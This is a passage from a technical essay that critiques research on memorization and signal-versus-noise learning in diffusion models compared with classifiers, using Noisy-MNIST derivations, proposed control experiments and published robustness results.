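Researchers use different thresholds for this ratio. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues, 2026) required it to be below 1/3. George and colleagues used 1/3 for Gaussian data and 1/2 for photographs of clothing. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) counts a generated image as memorized if its second nearest neighbour is at least 1.5 times as far away as its nearest, a ratio of at most 2/3.

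Random noise patches suit this test well. Any two are about 39.6 apart, with little variation, so an independent patch has a ratio close to 1, while a true copy has a ratio near zero.

However, the test fails when applied to reconstructions instead of newly generated images. At $t = 0.2$, the zero-output network's reconstruction of a training noise patch is at a distance of about 20 from the original and 44 from the others. The ratio is 0.44, so it would count as memorized under either threshold, 1/2 or 2/3. The best denoiser for the noise distribution has the same ratio. Both results are false positives, because the resemblance comes from the noisy input.

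Generation should therefore start from pure noise, but this requires networks for a whole series of diffusion times. Han and colleagues trained separate weights for each time and reported results for only two. George and colleagues partly solved this for their Gaussian data by adding diffusion noise to a training image up to $t = 0.1$, running the generation process from there, and checking whether it returned to the same image. The strict threshold matters in this design because a model that had learned the distribution perfectly and memorized none of the training set would still end at a ratio of about 0.43, by a calculation like the one above, which counts as new with a threshold of 1/3 but not with 1/2.

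For Noisy-MNIST, the researcher should measure distances separately for each half. In a whole-image distance at $s = 0.1$, the noise patch would outweigh the digit so much that the researcher would miss a copied digit beside new noise. Distances for the noise half should also use raw pixels. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* compares images in pixel space and in the feature space of Inception, a network trained on photographs. Such features may be useful for finding similar cats, but they are a poor choice for distinguishing patches of random noise.

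The two halves may also give different results. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) shows that a single model can memorize isolated training samples and still interpolate to produce new ones where the training data are dense. Noise patches are all isolated from one another, but many handwritten patches are nearly alike. If the result carries over from whole images to parts of images, which Merger and Goldt did not test, a flexible diffusion model trained on Noisy-MNIST should copy noise patches while still drawing new digits.

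### Varying the number of images and the length of training

Memorization depends on the size of the training set relative to the network, so testing at a single $n$ can be misleading. George and colleagues proved this dependence for networks with a first layer of fixed random features and a trained second layer. Such a network learns the distribution when it has fewer features than there are training images, but approaches the denoiser that reproduces training images when it has more features and trains on many draws of diffusion noise per image.

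More draws per image improve generalization below this boundary, where features are scarce, but strengthen memorization above it, where they are plentiful. With only one draw per image, the large networks showed no sign of memorization, and their test error at short diffusion times was at least a hundred times smaller than with unlimited draws. A network trained on only one noisy version of an image can't learn to remove every other possible noise from it.

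The experiments agreed with the theory. With 50 draws per image, the networks returned to the training image in a large share of 5,000 runs when they had more features than images, and in none when they had fewer. George and colleagues also trained U-Nets, a standard image network for diffusion models, on subsets of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Memorization again rose with the size of the network and the number of draws and fell with the number of images.

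The boundary does not apply to Han and colleagues' network, even though its 100 filters match its 100 training images, because the network squares its filter responses and uses the same filters in both layers. The boundary applies only to fixed random features with a separate trained layer. The limits derived above rule out accurate recall on the noise patch for any number of images.

For other networks, a researcher could train on 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 Noisy-MNIST images and plot the error on training and fresh noise patches for each. If the network memorizes small training sets, the two curves should start far apart and converge as $n$ grows, near 0.33 at $t = 0.2$. The number of draws per image should stay the same for every training set. In ordinary training, each pass through the data adds one draw per image, so the researcher should fix the number of passes. With a fixed number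 of training steps, a larger dataset would get fewer passes and so fewer draws per image.

Training time also matters, because diffusion models often learn the distribution first and memorize later. Nicoletti and colleagues tracked both stages by measuring the model's error in estimating the diffusion noise on fresh images. A network that outputs zero has an error of 1 per pixel. The error falls below 1 as the model learns the distribution, then rises as the model fits the training set. They define the start of pure memorization as the point where the error returns to 1.

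On the noise patch at $t = 0.2$, the lowest possible value on this scale is $\alpha^2 = 0.67$. But for Han and colleagues' network, the average error on fresh noise cannot fall below 1, so there is no first stage to observe on that half. In any new experiment, if the error on fresh noise stays at or above 1 from the start of training, the network has never learned to denoise the patch.

The timing can differ between classes too. Nicoletti and colleagues trained U-Nets on pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes, using 8,000 images per pair, and generated 500 images at each of 32 points during training. Each pair combined sneakers, whose pixels vary least, with one other class. When trained on sneakers and bags, the model memorized the more varied bags first. Across pairs, the delay between memorizing the two classes tended to grow with the variance of the other class, and changing the proportions of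 the classes altered it. This is a reason to report zeros and ones separately for Noisy-MNIST, especially at higher scale factors, where the greater variation among zeros contributes more to the whole image.

Comparing training losses is another way to predict memorization. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) calculates the loss of two reference denoisers, one that generalizes and one that memorizes as many training images as its number of parameters allows. It hypothesizes that these losses are enough to predict whether a trained model of the same size will generalize or memorize. The calculations are for Gaussian mixtures, so real digits would need their own reference denoisers. For the noise patch, the generalizing reference is the denoiser with an error of 0.33.

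### Showing what the network contributed

A figure can show most of these comparisons if it includes more than the original image and the reconstruction. The most useful addition is the noise estimate $\hat\varepsilon$, because it contains everything the network contributed. The figure can also show the true diffusion noise $\varepsilon$ beside it on the same colour scale. If the network denoises the digit half well, the two should look alike there. On the noise half, they can't match perfectly without memorization, because even the best denoiser for the distribution produces an estimate that has a correlation of only 0.57 with the true noise at $t = 0.2$.

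The zero-output reconstruction, $x_t/\alpha$, also belongs in the figure. It requires no network and takes one line of code. If a reader can't distinguish it from the trained model's reconstruction, the picture is not evidence of learning, even if it clearly shows the digit and the noise.

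## Comparing a classifier with a diffusion model on the same images

Han and colleagues' main conclusion is that a classifier learns mostly signal or mostly noise, depending on which side of a threshold the data fall, while a diffusion model learns both, in a proportion that changes gradually with the data. They call what the diffusion model learns "more balanced and comprehensive". Their conclusion rests on a theorem about training and on measured alignments, so it does not depend on the denoised images, which may be weak evidence.

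### What the theorem states

The theorem uses the same two-patch images as the one for classifiers. It covers one diffusion time and assumes that the number of filters stays constant as the problem grows. With high probability, the path of training then contains a stationary point with three properties:

- The alignments of all filters with both signal vectors have the same order of magnitude.
- The alignments of all filters with all the training noise patches have the same order of magnitude.
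- The ratio of a signal alignment to a noise alignment is of order $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$, meaning that it lies between two constant multiples of that quantity.

"Balanced" therefore describes the diffusion model only when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is near 1, where the signal and noise alignments are of similar size. At 0.01 the noise alignment is roughly a hundred times larger than the signal alignment, and at 100 the reverse is true. The two models differ most clearly near the classifier's threshold, where a modest change in the data switches the classifier between learning signal and learning noise but only slightly changes the diffusion model's ratio of the two alignments.

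### Why the ratio stays in proportion

In the classifier, each training step multiplies an alignment by a factor above 1, so a larger alignment also grows by a larger amount. The diffusion model's filters also square their responses, but the denoising loss pushes a filter $w$ towards a clean patch $x_0$ with a strength that doesn't depend on how well the two already align. The filter's response to a noisy patch is $\langle w, \alpha x_0 + \beta\varepsilon\rangle$, where $\varepsilon$ is the diffusion noise. Of the three terms in its square, only the cross term $2\alpha\beta\langle w,x_0\rangle\langle w,\varepsilon\rangle$ helps to estimate $\varepsilon$ on average. Averaging over the noise leaves a reward proportional to $\|w\|^2\langle w,x_0\rangle$, which pushes the filter towards $x_0$ with a strength of $\|w\|^2$.

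Early in training, the updates are therefore additions:

$$\langle w,\mu\rangle_{\text{new}} = \langle w,\mu\rangle + c\,\eta\,\|w\|^2\cdot\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{2},$$

$$\langle w,\xi_i\rangle_{\text{new}} = \langle w,\xi_i\rangle + c\,\eta\,\|w\|^2\cdot\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $c = 2\alpha\beta/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ filters. Han and colleagues give these updates up to constant factors. The constants here are a derivation from their loss, assuming two equal classes and ignoring both the products between different noise patches and the small part of each step that points along the filter itself.

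The ratio of the first increment to the second is $\frac{n}{2}\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$, the same as the ratio of growth rates in the classifier. The data give signal the same relative advantage over noise in both models, but this advantage compounds only in the classifier.

In an invented example, $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 4, so the signal grows at twice the rate of the noise, and every alignment starts at 0.001. At each step, the signal alignment grows by 20% and the noise alignment by 10%. These percentages apply to the current value in the classifier and to the starting value in the diffusion model.

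| Steps | Classifier: signal | Classifier: noise | Ratio | Diffusion model: signal | Diffusion model: noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 2.4 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.007 | 5.7 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 1.7 |
| 38 | 1.0 | 0.037 | 27 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | – | – | – | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The classifier's columns stop at 38 steps because growth slows once the signal alignment is large enough to lower the loss. By then the signal alignment is 27 times the noise alignment. If all the alignments started a thousand times smaller, that ratio would exceed 700, while the diffusion model's ratio would still settle at 2.

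Linear growth is only part of the explanation, since the diffusion model's alignments also grew exponentially later in the experiments. The ratio of signal to noise alignment is preserved because the increments of both alignments contain the same factor, $\|w\|^2$. As a filter gets longer, both of its alignments grow faster, whereas in the classifier each alignment speeds up only its own growth. Han and colleagues prove that the ratio keeps its order of magnitude through this later stage, until the terms that limit the filters' size become as strong as the terms that drive growth.

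### What the filters have learned

The same updates show that the filters may learn less than "comprehensive" suggests. Under the assumptions above, the pushes from all the training images add up to a push towards

$$\frac{\mu_{1}+\mu_{-1}}{2} + \bar\xi,$$

the average signal patch plus the average noise patch. Every filter moves towards this one pattern, which on Noisy-MNIST would be a zero and a one superimposed, with faint speckle on top.

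A filter's alignments with the two signal vectors therefore grow by equal amounts. The difference between its responses to a zero and to a one stays close to its random initial value, so a filter can have a large signal alignment and still be poor at telling the digits apart. In the classifier, a filter that supports ones becomes more aligned with the one and less aligned with the zero. This derivation covers only early training. The theorem guarantees that the two signal alignments have the same order of magnitude at the stationary point, so differences could develop later, but it doesn't prove that they do.

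More data also makes the diffusion model one-sided, because the average of the noise patches shrinks. At an SNR of 0.1, the ratio is on the order of 1 with 100 images and 100 with 10,000 images.

The pull towards a single average pattern is a property of Han and colleagues' network, not of denoising in general. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer denoiser with ReLU filters. If the denoiser has at least as many filters as training images, and the images are well separated, its loss has a local minimum at which each filter in use is a rescaled copy of one training image. A network trained on five photographs of faces stored them in its filters, while one trained on 10,000 captured general statistics of faces.

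Zhang, Li and colleagues also use the word "balanced" differently from Han and colleagues. They apply it to an image that activates many hidden units to a similar degree. Newly generated images did this, while memorized images produced "spiky" activity in a few units. Balance in this sense is a sign that the model has not memorized. For Han and colleagues, it means that the filters align with memorized noise as well as with the signal.

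### How well the two models match

Han and colleagues matched the models closely by training both on the same images and using a classifier that amounts to the diffusion model's hidden layer with a fixed output attached. The contrast appeared on both sides of the classifier's threshold in artificial data, at two diffusion times, and with both two and ten digits, so it is unlikely to depend on one particular setting.

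The first version of the abstract, from December 2024, describes the comparison as being "under identical settings". The published abstract rightly omits those words, because the tasks differ in a way that affects the result. Under the label loss, the noise patch is useful only for memorizing individual images, so a classifier could ignore it and still solve its task perfectly. The denoising loss covers every pixel, and half of the pixels are in the noise patch, so learning the noise, which is a failure in a classifier, is part of the diffusion model's task. The finding that the diffusion model learns both signal and noise therefore partly reflects what its loss requires.

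The networks' inputs also differ, since only the diffusion model receives images with diffusion noise added. Unlike practical diffusion models, this one uses the same weights to detect a pattern and to draw it, and it has separate weights for each diffusion time instead of one network shared across all times.

The theorems also give different guarantees. The classifier theorem guarantees a training loss of 0.1 or less, while the diffusion model theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where the loss may not be low.

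The pictures add little to the comparison, because a bright noise half means something different in an input gradient than in a denoised reconstruction.

### A fairer test

Han and colleagues computed the same inner products for both models. A better comparison would also correct these inner products for starting values and fresh noise, and measure how differently each filter in both models responds to the two digits.

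The researcher could also test what information each hidden layer contains. She or he would freeze both trained networks, record their filters' responses to new images with fresh noise, and train the same simple classifier on each set of responses to identify the digit. A second simple classifier would be trained to distinguish the training noise patches from fresh ones, using half of the training patches for training and the other half for testing. The first score measures usable signal and the second measures memorized noise, in the same units for both models.

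A third control would separate the effect of the loss from that of the noisy inputs. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) did this for photographs by training a diffusion model's encoder on the same noisy images, but with a label loss. The Noisy-MNIST equivalent is a classifier that receives digits and noise patches with diffusion noise added.

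Early in the quadratic classifier's training, with equal classes, the diffusion noise multiplies the growth rates of signal and noise by the same factor, $\alpha^2$, which is 0.67 at $t = 0.2$. Their ratio doesn't change, so the classifier should still switch abruptly from noise to signal. If it did, the loss would be the more likely cause of the contrast between the classifier and the diffusion model. The outcome is harder to predict in deeper networks.

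Until someone runs these proposed tests, the measured alignments support only the claim that, in these two small networks, the label loss amplifies a small advantage of signal or noise and the denoising loss does not. This claim is narrower than the published one.

### What denoisers learn first

Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that diffusion models also learn some features of the data more readily than others. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) gives an exact solution for the training of linear denoisers. These models learn each direction of variation in a time inversely proportional to the variance of the data along it, so they learn coarse structure long before fine detail.

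The following derivation applies this law to two-patch images, assuming a linear denoiser, identical signal vectors within each class and fewer training images than pixels. The difference between the two classes has variance $\|\mu\|^2/2$. The $n$ noise patches span only about $n$ directions, and their average variance along these is $\sigma^2 d/n$. The ratio of the class variance to the noise variance is again $\frac{n}{2}\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. For Noisy-MNIST with standardized pixels, the difference between the digits has variance 3.9 at a scale factor of 0.1 and 98 at 0.5, while the noise has variance 7.8. The model would therefore learn the digits half as fast as the noise at 0.1 and about twelve times as fast at 0.5.

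A linear denoiser stopped early could therefore look quite one-sided, so whether a diffusion model seems balanced depends on when it is measured. The law held in fully connected U-Nets but not in convolutional ones, where many directions emerged almost at once.

Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, found that a standard U-Net learns simple statistics before more complex ones. They trained it on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on real photographs and on artificial Gaussian images with the same mean and the same correlations between pairs of pixels. For about the first 1,000 steps, it denoised both equally well, so it was using only those simple statistics. After that, it did better on the real photographs. In a simplified model with $d$ pixels, they proved that learning pairwise correlations takes a number of samples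 roughly proportional to $d$, while learning more complex structure can take at least $d^3$. If the simple and complex structures are correlated, learning the complex structure also takes only roughly $d$ samples.

This order favours the noise patch because independent Gaussian values have no structure beyond their mean and variance. A flexible denoiser could therefore learn their full distribution by the end of the simple stage. For the digits, pairwise correlations capture the variation between zero-like and one-like images, but not the fact that almost no images lie in between. With limited training, such a model would learn the noise distribution completely and the digit distribution only in part.

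### When diffusion features separate the classes best

The alignments in the theorem measure how much signal the filters contain. Classification also depends on how well the network suppresses everything else, which varies with the diffusion time. *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) defines a signal-to-noise ratio for each class. The ratio is the average squared length of the part of the network's denoised output that lies in the directions typical of the image's true class, divided by the average squared length of the rest.

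In their data model, variation within the class's own directions has variance 1 and irrelevant variation has a smaller variance, $\delta^2$. If the diffusion noise has standard deviation $\sigma_t$ relative to the clean image, and the class is clear, the best denoiser multiplies the two parts by

$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma_t^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+\sigma_t^2}.$$

For $\delta = 0.2$, these factors are 0.96 and 0.5 at $\sigma_t = 0.2$, and 0.5 and 0.04 at $\sigma_t = 1$. Diffusion noise thus removes irrelevant detail faster than it removes the class. Too much noise makes the classes indistinguishable to the network, so the features are best at an intermediate noise level. Experiments on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet confirmed this peak, both in this ratio and in the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on the features. When a model began to memorize its training images, the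 peak faded and accuracy only declined as diffusion noise increased.

Han and colleagues tested two diffusion times, too few to reveal a peak. Noisy-MNIST might not have one in the same place anyway, because its irrelevant variation is strong. By a rough derivation, the best linear denoiser at $t = 0.2$ keeps 67% of the noise patch. At a scale factor of 0.1, it keeps 89% of the difference between the digits if the pixels are standardized, but only 47% if they run from 0 to 1. In the second case, diffusion noise erases the digit faster than it erases the noise patch.

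Methods that reproduce pixels may generally struggle with strong irrelevant features. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) concludes that such methods suit data with weak irrelevant features. When these features are strong, methods that predict a learned representation do better, because they don't have to reproduce the noise.

### Learning from the diffusion noise itself

A diffusion model can also learn patterns in the noise added during training. Deng, Ye and Guo (2026), in *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input*, trained models with noise from number sequences that contained regularities. In one test, they replaced the clean images with fresh random values, leaving only the noise to learn. With independent noise, the lowest possible error is 0.184, and a model trained with an ordinary random generator reached 0.187. Models trained on the patterned noise could go below 0.184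 on new noise from the same source, but their error was above 0.184 on independent noise. Shuffling the patterned values removed most of the advantage.

In models trained on real images, the patterned noise lowered the test loss but severely damaged the generated images. A diffusion model can therefore lower its denoising loss by learning shortcuts, much as a classifier can lower its label loss.

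NumPy's default generator showed no such effect, so ordinary random numbers are safe for Noisy-MNIST. The risk is in code that reuses a small set of diffusion noise samples to save time. Testing the trained model with noise from a new random seed would reveal the problem.

### Does balanced learning explain robustness?

Han and colleagues suggest that balanced learning may explain why classifiers built on diffusion models resist adversarial changes to images, reasoning that such changes are less likely to disturb what a diffusion model has learned. But their theorems compare networks trained on data with different signal-to-noise ratios, while an attack changes a test image without changing the network's weights. A network can be insensitive to the signal-to-noise ratio of its training data and still be vulnerable to attack. They report no attacks on their networks.

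The robustness that needs explaining is also smaller than it first appeared. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on the frozen features of diffusion models and reported meaningful robustness, though less than adversarial training gives. Such systems add random noise to an image when classifying it, which makes it hard for an attacker to find a change that causes an error. When Huang, Chen and Lin used an attack that averages over this randomness, accuracy under attack in one configuration fell from the reported 46.0% to 17.3%.

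*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar result for purification, in which a diffusion model cleans an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% to 23.7% once the random numbers were fixed. The remaining 23.7% is genuine, but most of the apparent protection came from randomness rather than what the model had learned.

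Huang, Chen and Lin trained a classifier adversarially while pulling its features towards those of a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack from 63.35% to 64.09%. Pulling them instead towards features learned from the same noisy images with a label loss reduced robustness, which is the best evidence that denoising contributes something. The classifier's input gradients may explain the result. The diffusion features lowered its overall sensitivity, while the label-trained features made it more sensitive to fine detail. The two sets of features therefore changed which patterns affect the classifier's answer, and this needn't involve any balance between signal and memorized noise.

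Generative classifiers offer a more direct test of whether modelling the whole image helps. They use a diffusion model that receives a class label along with the noisy image. To classify an image, the system denoises it once under each label and picks the label with the lowest error. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares them with ordinary classifiers on data where a shortcut, such as the background behind a bird, fails for some groups of images. On the bird photographs, the generative classifier's accuracy for the worst group was 79.4%, against 32.2% for an ordinary classifier with standard training.

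They also compared two linear methods on artificial data with one reliable feature, one shortcut and about a thousand noise values per example. With 32 training examples, the generative method did better when the noise was strong, because the ordinary classifier overfitted to the noise. When the noise was weak, the ordinary classifier did better. This agrees with Han and colleagues' view that training on labels is more vulnerable to noise than generative training when the signal-to-noise ratio is low.

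Another experiment by Li, Kumar and Pathak counts against the idea that learning everything in the input is enough. They trained the same text model on online comments in three ways. Accuracy for the worst group was 35.7% when the model learned only to predict the label, 35.4% when it also learned to model the text without the label, and 61.4% when it learned to model the text given the label. The diffusion model of Han and colleagues never receives a label, so its training resembles modelling the text without the label, which did not improve accuracy. The experiment tested shifts in text data rather than attacks on images, but it is the closest available test of their explanation.

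Noisy-MNIST suggests a simpler reason why a generative classifier might cope with noise. The argument is derived here and has not been tested. If a label-conditioned model has learned the distribution of the noise patches without memorizing any, and handles the two halves of each image separately, its error on the noise half is the same under the label "zero" as under the label "one". That error cancels when the system compares the two labels, so only the digit affects the answer. If the model has instead memorized which noise patches came with which label, the errors don't cancel, and the classifier can fail on new images as an ordinary one does.
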